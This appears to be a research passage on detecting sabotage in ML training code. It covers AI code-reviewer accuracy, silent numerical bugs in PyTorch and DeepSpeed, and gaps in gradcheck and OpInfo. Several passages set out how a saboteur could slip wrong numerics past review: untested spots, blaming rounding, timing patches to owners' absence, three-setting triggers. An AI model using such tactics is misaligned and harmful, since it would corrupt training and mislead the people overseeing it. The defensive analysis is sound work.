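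*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) measures how often an agent rejects good code, which neither benchmark does. It used 90 AI-written patches to Django, a Python web framework. All passed the usual tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. At its high effort setting, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 25 of the wrong patches (45%) and rejected 2 of the 35 correct ones (6%). Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, accepted between 51% and 78% of the wrong patches and rejected between 6% and 20% of the correct ones, depending on the effort setting.

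The 45% figure may be too harsh. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the stricter test may have required something that the original request did not. Two of the paper's three authors also work for a company that makes an AI review tool.

Even a low false-alarm rate is a problem when sabotage is rare. If 10 patches in 10,000 were malicious, an AI reviewer that performed as Opus 5.5 did at high effort would stop five or six of them and reject about 570 honest patches. With roughly 100 false alarms for every malicious patch stopped, maintainers would soon get used to overruling the reviewer.

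None of these studies covers GPU kernels. The nearest evidence on wrong formulas comes from *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), which planted one bug in each of several small Python functions. Claude always found textbook mistakes, such as a loop that stopped one step early. Other bugs broke a professional convention, for example by interpolating interest rates linearly when the convention is to use logarithms. Detection rates for these bugs ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and how obscure the convention was. Each experiment had only five functions, so these rates are weak evidence of typical performance, but it is plausible that detection depends on whether the reviewer knows what the code is supposed to do. An AI reviewer that knows the derivative of squared error will spot a missing factor of 2, but it can't know which of two functions is supposed to divide by the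 number of GPUs unless it reads both or someone has written that down.

AI comments also change how people review. In an experiment with 29 professional developers, *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) found that those who received an AI review concentrated on the parts of the code it mentioned and searched less elsewhere. Yang and colleagues add that these developers found more minor problems but no additional serious ones. A project could avoid narrowing the search in this way by having reviewers finish their own reading before they see the AI's comments. In PyTorch's playbook, by contrast, Edward Yang advises reviewers to put their questions to an AI first and take only the unresolved ones to a person. That saves time, but a reviewer could accept a confident wrong answer and stop looking into the question.

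### Why GPU kernels are hard to read

A GPU kernel usually splits its data into blocks called tiles, each handled by a group of threads. With tiles of 128, an array of 1,000 values needs eight tiles, which have room for 1,024. The kernel has to ignore the last 24 positions, usually with a mask. When computing a maximum, it must fill those positions with something lower than any value in the array. Filling them with zeros gives the wrong answer only if every value in the array is negative and the array doesn't divide evenly into tiles. A zero doesn't look suspicious, so a reviewer has to think of that combination to notice the defect.

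Indexing causes similar trouble. A matrix is stored in memory as one long sequence, so a kernel has to calculate the position of each element. Suppose a matrix has 100 columns, but the software pads each row to 104 places for speed. Counting from zero, the element in row 2, column 5 is at position 2 × 104 + 5 = 213. A kernel that multiplies by 100 reads position 205 instead. The same code is correct for any matrix without padding, so the reviewer needs to know how every caller stores its data to judge it.

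Developers also fuse operations, doing several steps in one kernel to avoid writing intermediate results to memory. A fused kernel might multiply two matrices, add a second term and apply dropout. The reviewer then has no intermediate values to inspect, and the kernel may interleave the steps in an order that looks nothing like the formula. Many kernels also have separate branches for different generations of GPU, and a reviewer may have only one generation to test on.

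Sometimes the code in a patch is correct and the result is still wrong. Rathnasuriya, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Real-World Bugs in Tile Programs for Automated Bug Detection*, examined 301 bugs in eight systems that translate tile-based programs into GPU code, including Triton and parts of PyTorch. Many gave wrong results silently, often only for certain array sizes, especially near the edges of tiles. Almost half involved data types or operators. Careful reading of a kernel would not reveal these bugs, because they are in the translator. Li, Fazzini and Chen (2026), in *CUDABeaver*, likewise trace failures in CUDA, NVIDIA's GPU programming system, to interactions between hardware, compiler decisions, memory and the timing of parallel work, very little of which is visible in a diff.

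### Fewer eyes on more code

Few people can review such code well. Early rules in PyTorch's *Add GitHub merge rules* let certain patches merge on GitHub if a named person had reviewed them. The rules listed two people for the code that fuses GPU operations, and a review from either was enough.

The amount of code to review is also growing. Developers surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) said that AI-assisted writing had brought more and larger patches, and those who used AI reviewers did not report less difficulty keeping up. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in open-source AI projects, another person formally reviewed about 80% of patches with no sign of AI authorship. The rate for AI-assisted patches was typically 8 percentage points lower. By June 2026, human comments per thousand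 lines had fallen to 46% of their early-2024 level for ordinary patches and 36% for AI-assisted ones. Falls this large suggest that people are reading less closely, although comments are an imperfect measure of attention because AI tools may now catch small problems before a person looks.

The evidence that an AI-written GPU kernel works may also be weak. Benchmarks for these kernels usually check whether the output is close to PyTorch's. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) examined five such benchmarks and kernel-writing systems and found that none varied the array size or number format while checking correctness. A kernel with the padding mistake above could pass these checks.

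PyTorch's rules are meant to protect reviewers' time. According to Yang, authors should keep cosmetic edits out of patches that change behavior and suggest a reading order for large patches. Anyone who wants to submit many AI-written fixes should first get agreement that they are worth reviewing. Separating cosmetic edits also helps reviewers catch sabotage, because a changed constant is harder to see among 300 reformatted lines.

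PyTorch's *Pull request review etiquette* explains that a reviewer can also block a patch by formally requesting changes. Under a planned rule, some patches would have to wait until the owner of the affected code approves them. If the owner didn't respond within a set time, normal review would be enough, so a saboteur could wait to submit a patch until the owner was on vacation. For files that compute gradients or combine them across GPUs, a project could name a deputy to approve patches when the owner doesn't respond, instead of falling back on normal review.

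LLVM, a compiler project, requires contributors to label patches that contain a lot of AI-generated material. Labels help reviewers decide where to spend their time, but they depend on the contributor's honesty.

### An experiment nobody has run

No published experiment has planted malicious numerical changes in the live review of a major training framework. The detection rates above come from other kinds of code, and mostly from accidental bugs. Researchers could measure the detection rate for numerical code without repeating the mistakes of the University of Minnesota study.

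A study of reviewers should use a private copy of the framework so that no flawed code can reach users. The project's leaders and an ethics board would approve the plan in advance. Experienced maintainers would volunteer and be paid for their time. They would agree to take part in a study of code review and learn its exact purpose at the end. They could withdraw at any point, and their employers would never see individual results.

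Each volunteer would review a normal mix of patches, a few of which would reintroduce numerical bugs that developers fixed long ago. Others would be legitimate patches that change the last digits of the results, because otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. Volunteers would have the tests, the full code and whatever AI tools they normally use. Half would receive a warning to look for altered numerics. The 2022 Java experiment suggests that the warning could matter more than anything else, and comparing the two halves would measure its effect.

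The researchers should decide beforehand what counts as catching the bug. If a reviewer objects only to something else, the researchers should fix that problem and resubmit the patch with the planted bug still in it, a step the Minnesota study left out. About 100 independent reviews of flawed patches would be enough to tell a catch rate of 50% from one of 35% or 65%. The reviews should cover many different bugs, since 100 reviews of one bug would reveal little about how often reviewers catch others.

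Researchers could test AI reviewers first, because this doesn't require consent. At $3 each, 1,000 reviews would cost about $3,000. *Measuring the Checker* (2026) ran a similar test on automated checks, planting small errors in GPU kernels offline to see whether benchmarks detect them. The work involved no human subjects or deployed systems, so its ethics statement could be short.

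## How long have accidental numerical bugs gone unnoticed?

Until someone runs such an experiment, the best evidence about numerical code comes from accidental bugs that got past a training framework's reviewers and tests.

### How common silent bugs are

*Toward Understanding Deep Learning Framework Bugs* (Chen et al., 2022) classifies 1,000 fixed bugs from TensorFlow, PyTorch, MXNet and DL4J. Of these, 514 caused a crash and 243 gave wrong results without crashing. PyTorch had 79 of the wrong-result bugs, more than any other framework, and in 46 of them the error was in an intermediate value, where a user is unlikely to look.

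Somebody had to notice each of these bugs before anyone could fix it. Wrong numbers are often harder to notice than crashes, so silent bugs probably make up more than a quarter of all the bugs in these frameworks.

In *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (2021), Tambon and colleagues read 1,168 problem reports on GitHub and confirmed 77 silent bugs in TensorFlow and its model-building interface, Keras, by reproducing each one. The 103 TensorFlow users they surveyed generally agreed that such bugs do significant harm.

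*Understanding LLM-Centric Challenges for Deep Learning Frameworks* (2025) sorted a much larger set of roughly 26,000 bug reports, of which 1,530 (6%) concerned unstable arithmetic, low-precision errors or mismatched number formats. This figure is compatible with the 24.3% from Chen and colleagues because it counts a type of cause, while theirs counts a symptom. For example, a wrong scaling factor in the training loop produces wrong numbers, but it could easily be classified under training logic, a category with 4,314 reports.

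### Wrong answers from the PyTorch compiler

The most detailed survey covers torch.compile, the PyTorch compiler, which translates a model's Python code into faster code for a particular processor. A fault in the translation can make a correct model give wrong answers. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler*, counted 296 issues that PyTorch's developers had marked as high priority in the year to April 2025. Of these, 57 (19%) were about compiled models silently giving wrong outputs, almost as many as were about compiled models crashing.

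They then searched two years of closed issues and found 116 such bugs that developers had confirmed and fixed. They used the 77 bugs they could reproduce on ordinary hardware to test five fuzzers, which are programs that generate many test cases. These fuzzers generate small models and compare each model's output before and after compilation.

| Where the bug was | Typical cause | Bugs studied | Bugs in the test | Found by any fuzzer |
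|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating operations | An unstable formula, or an unhandled special case | 44 | 33 | 17 |
| Managing memory | Losing track of two names for the same data | 39 | 22 | 6 |
| Reading the model's code | Leaving out or misreading a step | 23 | 15 | 0 |
| Elsewhere | A wrong compiler setting | 10 | 7 | 3 |

Together the fuzzers found 26 of the 77 bugs, and no single fuzzer found more than 12. The largest group in the study was 25 bugs in operations that overwrite an array instead of creating a new one. In 17 of these, the compiler had failed to track an alias. Aliases also made many use-after-free bugs in the Linux kernel hard for reviewers to see.

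Most of the 116 bugs were logic errors, not rounding errors. They went unnoticed because nobody had run the cases that trigger them, so a stricter tolerance would not have helped. One model in the study was supposed to return the next number from a list each time it ran. Over six runs it should have returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, but the compiled version returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5. The last two outputs are badly wrong, but a fuzzer that runs each compiled model once gets only the first output, which is correct.

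Li and colleagues also built a tool that uses a language model to alter PyTorch's existing compiler tests so that they resemble past bugs. Starting from 341 tests, all of which passed, it found 23 new bugs. PyTorch's developers confirmed all 23 and marked 14 as high priority, so serious bugs had gone unnoticed in cases very similar to ones PyTorch already tested.

At least one compiler bug affected a large training run. Li and colleagues say that it stopped a language model in the OLMo family from converging. The issue they cite describes a milder problem in its title, "OLMo in-loop evals change with torch.compile() in 2.7.0". This suggests that the team noticed the bug because test scores measured during training changed when they used the compiler.

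### The wrong average

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and their loss is normally an average over tokens. If a batch of text is too large for a GPU's memory, the framework can split it into micro-batches, process them in turn, and add up the gradients before changing the weights. This method, called gradient accumulation, should give the same result as processing the whole batch at once, apart from rounding.

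Gradient accumulation splits a batch into micro-batches, and it should give the same loss as processing the whole batch at once. For years it often didn't, because the code averaged the loss within each micro-batch and then averaged those averages. Suppose one micro-batch has 2 tokens and the other has 8, and the losses in each add up to 8. The micro-batch averages are 4 and 1, so the code computes a loss of 2.5, but the correct average over all 10 tokens is 1.6.

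mean of means = ½ × (8/2 + 8/8) = ½ × (4 + 1) = 2.5

true mean = (8 + 8) / (2 + 8) = 1.6

The gradient is wrong in the same way. Every token should have a weight of 1/10, but the wrong formula gives tokens in the short micro-batch a weight of 1/4 and tokens in the long one 1/16. With 5 tokens in each micro-batch, both formulas give 1.6, so a test using texts of equal length would pass.

Daniel and Michael (2024), in *Bugs in LLM Training*, credit Zhaofeng with discovering the error in 2021 and Benjamin Marie with rediscovering it in October 2024. They fixed it in their own library, Unsloth, on October 15, 2024, and two days later reported that they had worked with Hugging Face on a fix for its widely used training code. The error therefore lasted about three years after its discovery.

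The gradient accumulation bug may have gone unnoticed partly because rounding error was a plausible explanation for the discrepancy it caused. A popular theory was that the error came from adding up many gradients, although researchers had found the same discrepancy when they added the gradients in fp32. The discrepancy can also be small. In the PyTorch forum thread *Gradient accumulation gives different results compared to full batch*, a user reported first-step losses of 4.0953 and 4.0978 for two ways of splitting the same batch. Nobody established the cause in that case, but a gap of 0.06% is easy to attribute to rounding.

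Daniel and Michael trained on batches of 16 texts, split into micro-batches in five different ways, and the loss was always higher with more micro-batches. When they stopped dividing by the number of tokens, all the loss curves matched, so the division was the cause. They also measured the distance between the final weights and those from unsplit training. Rounding alone accounted for a distance of 0.0068, the noise floor to expect between two correct runs. With the wrong average, the distance was roughly three to four times that, between 0.0196 and 0.0286. They did not measure whether the resulting models were worse.

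Their article includes a proof that the wrong average always gives a higher loss, but the proof assumes that every text has the same total loss, however long it is. If the average loss is 1 in the short micro-batch above and 4 in the long one, the mean of means is still 2.5 but the true mean is 3.4, so the wrong average is too low. A monitor that checked only for losses that are too high would miss this error.

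In *Bugs in LLM Training*, a forum discussion of the article, a commenter called xcodevn argued that the old formula was a feature, not a bug, because it gave every example equal weight. It does so only if each micro-batch holds exactly one example. Otherwise an example's weight depends on how many examples fit into memory together, which nobody would choose on purpose. Still, a saboteur whose change was discovered could offer a similar defense, and some people would accept it.

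Hugging Face's training code now divides by the number of tokens the model has to predict, according to its documentation. Related errors have continued to appear elsewhere. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that TRL, a reinforcement learning library, has a length bias that users can avoid only by choosing a different loss setting. DeepSpeed's *Fix shared loss gradient accumulation* (August 2026) corrected a case in which the code divided only part of a gradient by the number of micro-batches.

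### Gradients that never reached the optimizer

DeepSpeed, a library for training large models, also had a worse bug. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) traces it to a patch from September 2024.

To save GPU memory, users can keep the optimizer on the CPU, and the GPU then has to send it the accumulated gradients. After the patch, the GPU still added up the gradients correctly, but it copied the total to the CPU after the first micro-batch and not after later ones. Suppose two micro-batches produce the gradients from the one-weight model, 6 and −4, which the code halves to 3 and −2 before adding them. The total of 1 should move the weight from 2 to 1.9, but the optimizer receives only the 3 and moves the weight to 1.7. With 16 micro-batches, the optimizer would receive the gradient from the first and miss the other 15.

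A model can still learn under these conditions, since one micro-batch is a small but fair sample of the data, but it learns less well. The bug lasted about 19 months, until April 2026, and affected several tools built on DeepSpeed, including TRL and Llama-Factory. The researchers who described it found that an earlier study had used the affected setup for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers.

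The fix moved one line so that the copy happens after every micro-batch. The researchers found that the fixed code's average loss and gradient size matched those from two separate optimizers, DeepSpeed's GPU version and one from PyTorch.

The bug appeared only when the optimizer was on the CPU and the batch was split into several micro-batches, so only a test that combined the two would have failed. A single test could have caught both this bug and the wrong average by splitting a batch of texts of different lengths in several ways, with the optimizer on the CPU, and checking that the final weights were nearly the same.

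### Frozen weights on Apple GPUs

Simon (2025), in *the bug that taught me more about PyTorch*, describes training a small two-layer network on a MacBook whose loss stopped falling too early. Simon assumed this was user error and spent days changing settings and rewriting the loss function. A clearer clue then came from the weights, which were changing normally in one layer but were still identical to their starting values in the other.

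The optimizer was Adam, which keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient. It divides the first average by the square root of the second, so that weights with large and small gradients move at similar speeds. In the frozen layer, the average gradient was as high as 196,000 but the average squared gradient was exactly zero, which is impossible if the arithmetic is right. Dividing by almost zero should have moved a weight by about 20 billion in one step, and Simon would have seen that immediately. But the operation that applies the update had the same fault and left the weights unchanged, which hid the first error.

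The fault depended on how PyTorch arranged the numbers in memory. PyTorch normally stores a matrix with rows (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6) as 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6. To swap its rows and columns, PyTorch can leave the numbers where they are and read them in a different order. Apple's GPU software could not write to an array with this arrangement, so PyTorch made a temporary copy in the normal order and computed the right answer there. Some operations then copied the answer back, but the two that failed discarded it. Simon had created the frozen layer by swapping the rows and columns of the other layer.

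Precision was suspected here too, but it was not the cause. Training worked when Simon switched to 64-bit numbers, and Claude suggested that a value had overflowed. The switch had also moved the work to the CPU, because Apple's GPU does not support 64-bit numbers. Training in fp32 on the CPU worked as well, which pointed to the GPU code.

When Simon published this account in October 2025, the bug was already fixed in recent versions of PyTorch. Simon was using version 2.2.1, and an Apple engineer had fixed both operations for version 2.4 in 2024. The forum thread *MPS working group?* mentions a report from before the fix, issue 118115, about wrong results from one of the operations on arrays with this arrangement. PyTorch numbers its issues in order, so that report is older than issue 122016, which developers resolved in early April 2024.

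The bug's start date is less certain. PyTorch's *MPS* suggests that developers were already patching the Apple version of one of these operations in about 2022, but the fault could be newer. The operation also had a test. When PyTorch developers extended it to mixed number formats, they noted that it did not cover every combination, and the bug shows it did not cover memory arrangement either.

Issue 122016 was about a much more visible error, which anyone could see by printing a tiny array. After a change in Apple's operating system, a user who set three numbers to 0, 1 and 3 got 0, 3 and 3. PyTorch had a fix by April 5, 2024.

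While writing the account, Simon found the same fault in the latest version of PyTorch, in operations that fill an array with random numbers. These operations left an array of zeros unchanged if it had the unusual arrangement. An earlier attempted fix, PyTorch's *Fix random_mps_impl to accept non-contiguous tensors*, had run into five new test failures. Each operation has to copy back its own result, so fixing one doesn't fix the others.

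Another fault in PyTorch's Apple code was reported in September 2026. *Silent Failures Beyond the 32-Bit Index Range* (2026) reports that multiplying very large matrices gave wrong answers without raising an error, and that the failures could be reproduced in 11 PyTorch releases. A GPU kernel numbers the positions in an array, and a 32-bit number can count about 4.3 billion positions, as many as there are in a square matrix with 65,536 rows. Whether a multiplication failed depended on the matrices' size, their layout in memory and the PyTorch version. Tests on small matrices could not have revealed the fault, however strict their tolerance.

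### Who noticed

Reviewers found none of these bugs, partly because a survey of released code excludes bugs that were caught in review. People found most of them by comparing a result with a second one, obtained by processing the batch whole, running on a CPU, or running the same model without the compiler. *TTrace* (2025) used this approach on Megatron-LM and detected 14 silent bugs, three of them new.

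Tests that examine only the model would miss most such errors. *torchtest2* (2026) examined 18 silent training errors that another project had collected. Tests of this kind could not catch 15 of them because the errors were in the code around the model, such as distributed training, data loading or the compiler.

Users sometimes notice a bug without any comparison if the results are bad enough, although this doesn't tell them the cause. InfoQ (2025) reported that a compiler bug affected answers from Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks in 2025. The bug was in the software that ran the finished model, not in training. Two unrelated faults caused other symptoms at about the same time, and Anthropic said the mix of complaints did not point to any single cause.

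Some of the delay came after a bug was noticed. Somebody spotted the wrong average about three years before it was fixed. Framework maintainers could shorten such delays by not closing a report of a numerical discrepancy as "rounding" until someone has shown that rounding can explain it. Repeating the computation in higher precision is often enough to check this, because higher precision should shrink a rounding error but not an error caused by a wrong formula.

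### From accident to malice

These cases show that wrong code can pass review and stay in a major framework for more than a year. They do not show how likely that is, because researchers can study only bugs that have been found. Suppose developers introduce 100 bugs and find half within a month and the other half after ten years. Anyone surveying the known bugs after two years would see only the first 50 and conclude that bugs last less than a month. Li and colleagues restricted their sample further, to issues that developers had closed and fixed.

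Many silent bugs seem to remain. *Grounding Deep Learning Framework Testing in Data Flow* (2026) describes a fuzzer that led to 55 new bug reports for PyTorch and MindSpore, another framework. Of these, 18 were about silent changes to values or gradients. Another fuzzer, described in *May the Feedback Be with You!* (2025), found that the PyTorch compiler treated a value as always positive when it could be zero. PyTorch's developers gave that bug their highest priority. Individual stories, though, are biased toward long-lived bugs, since people are more likely to write about a bug that lasted for years than one that lasted for days.

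A saboteur can choose a spot that the tests don't cover and also have an innocent explanation ready. If someone finds a discrepancy, the saboteur could steer the investigation toward rounding error, whereas an honest author would usually help to find the cause.

A saboteur also faces constraints that don't apply to accidental bugs. The error has to occur in the victim's training runs, so a fault that needs an Apple GPU would be useless against a company that trains on NVIDIA hardware. The harm has to be large enough to matter but not so large that somebody investigates. In one case in *What Broke & Why*, new weights never reached the copy of the model that was generating answers, and the reward didn't move at all, which is hard to overlook. But large harm can also go unnoticed for a long time. The DeepSpeed bug discarded most of the gradient in some setups and still lasted 19 months.

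The wrong average and the missing copies on Apple GPUs look like oversights in the original code. If so, reviewers never saw a patch break working code, as they would if a saboteur changed code that already worked. The DeepSpeed bug is the closest parallel, because a patch broke working code and got through review.

Many of these bugs needed two ordinary conditions at once, such as several micro-batches and an optimizer on the CPU. Testing every configuration of a framework is impractical, but testing every pair of settings takes few runs. If a framework has 30 options that are either on or off, eight well-chosen runs cover every combination of values for any two of them. Each run still needs a trusted result to compare against, and a saboteur who knew about the scheme could make the error depend on three settings. That would require a more elaborate condition in the code, though, which would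 give a reviewer more to question.

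## What do PyTorch's gradcheck and OpInfo tests verify, and what do they miss?

PyTorch builds models from operators, single operations such as addition or matrix multiplication. Its developers test operators with two main tools, gradcheck and OpInfo. Gradcheck compares an operator's gradient with an estimate made from its output. OpInfo is a collection of records describing the operators, which PyTorch uses to generate thousands of tests, including gradchecks. A patch that tampers with an operator would normally have to pass both kinds of test.

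### How gradcheck works

An operator's gradient usually comes from a formula that a developer wrote by hand. Gradcheck estimates the same gradient without the formula. It moves the input a tiny distance ε in each direction and measures how much the output changes. PyTorch's *Gradcheck mechanics* (2026) gives the calculation, a central difference:

numerical gradient = (f(x + ε) − f(x − ε)) / 2ε

For f(x) = x³ at x = 1, the exact gradient, 3x², is 3. Gradcheck estimates the gradient by moving the input by ε in both directions, which gives 3 + ε², or 3.000000000001 with the default ε of 0.000001. Moving the input in only one direction would give about 3.000003, a much larger error.

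The operator passes if the two gradients are close enough:

|a − n| ≤ atol + rtol × |n|

Here a is the gradient from the formula and n is the estimate. The absolute tolerance, atol, matters mainly when the gradient is close to zero, while the relative tolerance, rtol, allows larger errors on larger gradients. The defaults in PyTorch's *torch.autograd.gradcheck.gradcheck* are 0.00001 for atol and 0.001 for rtol. In the example, the allowed error is 0.00001 + 0.001 × 3 = 0.00301, so a faulty formula that gave 3.0015 would pass and one that gave 3.006 would fail.

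These defaults assume double precision (fp64), which stores about 16 digits, and PyTorch warns that the check will likely fail with less. In fp32, rounding 1.000001 and 0.999999 changes the estimate for x³ to about 2.95, so the correct gradient of 3 would fail. Gradcheck therefore tests gradients in fp64, which hardly anyone uses to train large models.

Most operators have many inputs and outputs. Their gradients form a table called the Jacobian, with a row for each output and a column for each input. An operator that turns one 5 × 5 matrix into another has 25 inputs and 25 outputs, so its Jacobian has 625 entries. Gradcheck builds this table twice and compares the two versions entry by entry. For the numerical version, it fills each column by changing one input slightly, which takes two runs of the operator per input, or 50 in all. For the version based on the formula, it fills each row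 by running the backward pass once for that output. The Jacobian for a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix would have a trillion entries, so gradcheck is practical only on small arrays.

### Consistent but wrong

In the one-weight model, leaving the factor of 2 out of the gradient formula changed the first GPU's gradient from 6 to 3. Gradcheck would catch this easily. The loss on that GPU is (3w − 5)², and moving w slightly to either side of 2 gives a gradient estimate of 6, which doesn't match the formula's 3.

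Gradcheck compares an operator's gradient with a numerical estimate based on the operator's own output, so it doesn't check whether the operator computes the intended function. If a patch replaced x³ with 1.1x³ and adjusted the gradient formula to match, both gradients would be 3.3 at x = 1 and the operator would pass. Someone would have to compare the output with a reference implementation to find the error.

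The result also depends on which inputs the test uses. ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. At that point, the central difference gives 0.5, while PyTorch's formula gives 0. Neither value is necessarily wrong, according to PyTorch, but the test fails. Developers therefore have good reason to leave such points out of their tests, but then this check doesn't cover the code that handles them.

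### Fast mode and repeated runs

Comparing every entry of the Jacobian is slow, so gradcheck has a fast mode, which is off by default. It draws a random weight for each input and each output and compares only the weighted sum of all the entries. This sum is vᵀJu in PyTorch's documentation, where J is the Jacobian, u holds the input weights and v holds the output weights. Estimating the sum numerically takes two runs of the operator, with all the inputs changed at once, and computing it from the gradient formula takes one backward pass.

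Fast mode can miss a large error in one gradient entry because it compares a weighted sum of the entries within a tolerance. PyTorch describes fast mode as faster "without affecting its correctness", which would be true if the comparison were exact, because an error in any entry would almost certainly change the sum. Suppose an operator cubes 100 separate numbers, all equal to 1, so that each gradient is 3. For simplicity, let every input weight be 0.1 and every output weight be 1. The sum is 100 × 0.1 × 3 = 30, and the relative tolerance alone allows an error of 0.03. If one gradient is 3.2 instead of 3, the sum is 30.02 and the operator passes. The full comparison would reject it, because 0.2 is more than 60 times the allowance for a single entry. Fast mode is about as sensitive as the full comparison when an error affects every gradient in proportion, as a missing factor of 2 does.

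PyTorch's developers kept the slow tests running when they introduced fast mode. *Implement faster gradcheck but not enabled for most things* describes a plan to later switch all tests with real-number inputs to fast mode, except where it failed. Maintainers could still require the full comparison for any operator whose gradient code a patch touches, which would add little testing time because most patches touch only a few operators.

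PyTorch also has a test for second derivatives, gradgradcheck, which treats the gradient formula as a function and runs gradcheck on it. For x³ at x = 1, it compares the second derivative, 6, with a numerical estimate. This test can pass even when the first derivative is wrong. If the code returned 2x² instead of 3x² as the gradient of x³, PyTorch would differentiate that formula to get 4x, and the numerical estimate would agree.

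Gradcheck also runs the backward pass twice on the same input and by default requires identical results. Some correct GPU kernels fail this test because they add numbers in an order that varies between runs. PyTorch's *Allow nondet_tol for nondeterminism in gradcheck and gradgradcheck* describes an adjustable tolerance that developers added for this reason, and notes that the check compares only two runs. A fault that changed one run in 100 would show up in about 2% of comparisons.

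### How OpInfo generates tests

With OpInfo, developers write one record per operator, and general-purpose test templates use it to test the operator. Writing separate tests for hundreds of operators would take a lot of work, and developers would forget some. PyTorch's *OpInfo for nn.functional.layer_norm*, for example, added a record and a reference test for layer normalization, an operator in most language models. Layer normalization subtracts the mean from a list of numbers and divides by their standard deviation, so 1, 2, 3 becomes roughly −1.22, 0, 1.22.

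| Part of the record | For layer normalization | What the tests do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sample inputs | Small arrays, with and without a learned scale and offset | Run the operator on them |
| Data types | Floating-point formats, including bf16 | Check that the list is right, and repeat many tests in several formats |
| Reference function | A separate version written with NumPy, a Python math library | Compare the outputs |
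| Gradient support | Yes | Run gradcheck and gradgradcheck |
| Skips and expected failures | Known exceptions, if any | Leave a test out, or run it and expect it to fail |
| Tolerance overrides | Looser or tighter limits for particular tests | Replace the usual tolerance |

Each template then runs once for every suitable combination of operator, device and data type. Ten templates, two devices and four data types would give 80 tests from one record. Each test's name shows its combination. In a 2026 guide to its tests, PyTorch gives the example `TestCommonCUDA.test_variant_consistency_eager_torch_matmul_cuda_float32`, which runs matrix multiplication on an NVIDIA GPU in fp32. Its template checks that the different ways of calling an operator give the same answer, including the in-place version, which overwrites its input instead of creating a new array.

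Other templates check that an operator gives the same results when its input has an unusual memory layout, raises the right errors, and behaves the same after an older PyTorch compiler has processed it. Most of these tests compare one way of running the operator with another. According to a comment in PyTorch's *core.py*, the file that defines OpInfo, an OpInfo record does not necessarily verify that the operator is implemented correctly, and developers must usually write further tests. Operators that treat each number separately, such as the exponential function, are an exception because PyTorch compares them with NumPy on a very large set of values.

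The reference function is optional. For operators without one, PyTorch compares CPU results with GPU results, according to a comment in PyTorch's *test ops*. This can catch a mistake in a GPU kernel, because the CPU uses different code, but not a mistake in code that both devices share, since both results would be wrong in the same way. A patch to shared code therefore needs to be checked against a reference from outside PyTorch, even if the operator passes on both devices.

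### Coverage by type of change

| Code that changes | What covers it | Test that would help close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Low-precision paths | OpInfo, mainly for outputs. Gradcheck uses fp64. | Compare bf16 gradients with fp64 gradients from the same inputs |
| Large or unusual shapes | OpInfo, mostly at small sizes, and some hand-written tests | Use sizes just below, at and above each tile boundary, plus one beyond the 32-bit limit |
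| Memory layouts | OpInfo, for outputs and gradients | Update arrays with unusual layouts in place |
| Particular GPU models | Gradcheck and OpInfo, but only on models in the test machines | Run the same tests on every GPU model used for training |
| Compiled or fused paths | A separate suite that compiles OpInfo's operators | Compare small models before and after compilation, over several runs |
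| Optimizers | A separate suite | Run ten steps beside a plain fp64 version, for every pair of settings |
| Random operators | OpInfo, but exact comparison is often impossible | Count outcomes over many draws |
| Multi-GPU code | Separate suites | Recompute the combined gradient from each GPU's own gradient |

The low-precision gap is probably the most important, because large models do most of their training arithmetic in 16 or fewer bits. If a kernel has separate code for bf16, gradcheck never runs it. The added test would run the backward pass in bf16 and compare the result with the fp64 gradient, which gradcheck has already verified. The test needs a looser tolerance because bf16 numbers near 3 are about 0.016 apart, but it would still catch a missing factor of 2.

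PyTorch's standard test dimensions are 20, 10, 5 and 3. A matrix multiplication kernel that works in tiles of 128 can handle a 20 × 20 matrix in one tile, so the test would never reach the code that combines results from several tiles. PyTorch has a larger set of inputs for some operators, but only a few tests use it, and some tests run only the first sample.

The sample inputs are small because PyTorch runs so many tests. PyTorch's *OpInfos FAQ* (2021) estimated that each patch triggered 17 builds of about half an hour each and about 11 full test runs of one and a half to two hours each. A project could keep the small tests for most patches and add tests with large shapes only when a patch changes a kernel.

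OpInfo covers memory layouts better. The template in PyTorch's *Adds reference vs. noncontiguous OpInfo test* runs each operator forward and backward on the same numbers, stored contiguously and noncontiguously, and compares the outputs and gradients. The frozen weights on Apple GPUs came from writing results into noncontiguous arrays, as happens when such an array is updated in place. Tests that check in-place updates only on contiguous arrays, and noncontiguous arrays only as inputs to ordinary calls, would miss a fault that occurs only when the two are combined.

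PyTorch's *test_torchinductor_opinfo.py* runs OpInfo's operators through the current compiler. It tests each operator alone, so it can miss errors in fused kernels. An OpInfo record also has a setting that skips the comparison between compiled and uncompiled results, so a reviewer should check whether a patch turns that setting on.

PyTorch tests optimizers and multi-GPU code in separate test suites, and the training loop may belong to another project. Neither gradcheck nor OpInfo could have caught the wrong average in gradient accumulation or the missing gradients in DeepSpeed, because the operators were correct.

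### OpInfo as an acceptance test for AI-written kernels

Meta has used OpInfo to decide whether to accept kernels that an AI system wrote. *Agentic Operator Generation for ML ASICs* (Hammond, Markosyan and colleagues, 2025) describes TritorX, which writes kernels for Meta's own AI chips. A language model receives an operator's documentation and three example kernels, and writes a new one. TritorX runs the new kernel on OpInfo's sample inputs and compares the results with the CPU's. If a test fails, the model receives the input and both outputs and tries again. A separate program rejects cheating, such as a kernel that calls PyTorch's existing version of the operator.

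TritorX produced kernels that passed all their OpInfo tests for 481 of 568 operators (84.7%). The tests totaled more than 20,000. Hammond and colleagues had left out operators with 900 or more tests. They also left out random operators, because the CPU and Meta's chips generate random numbers differently.

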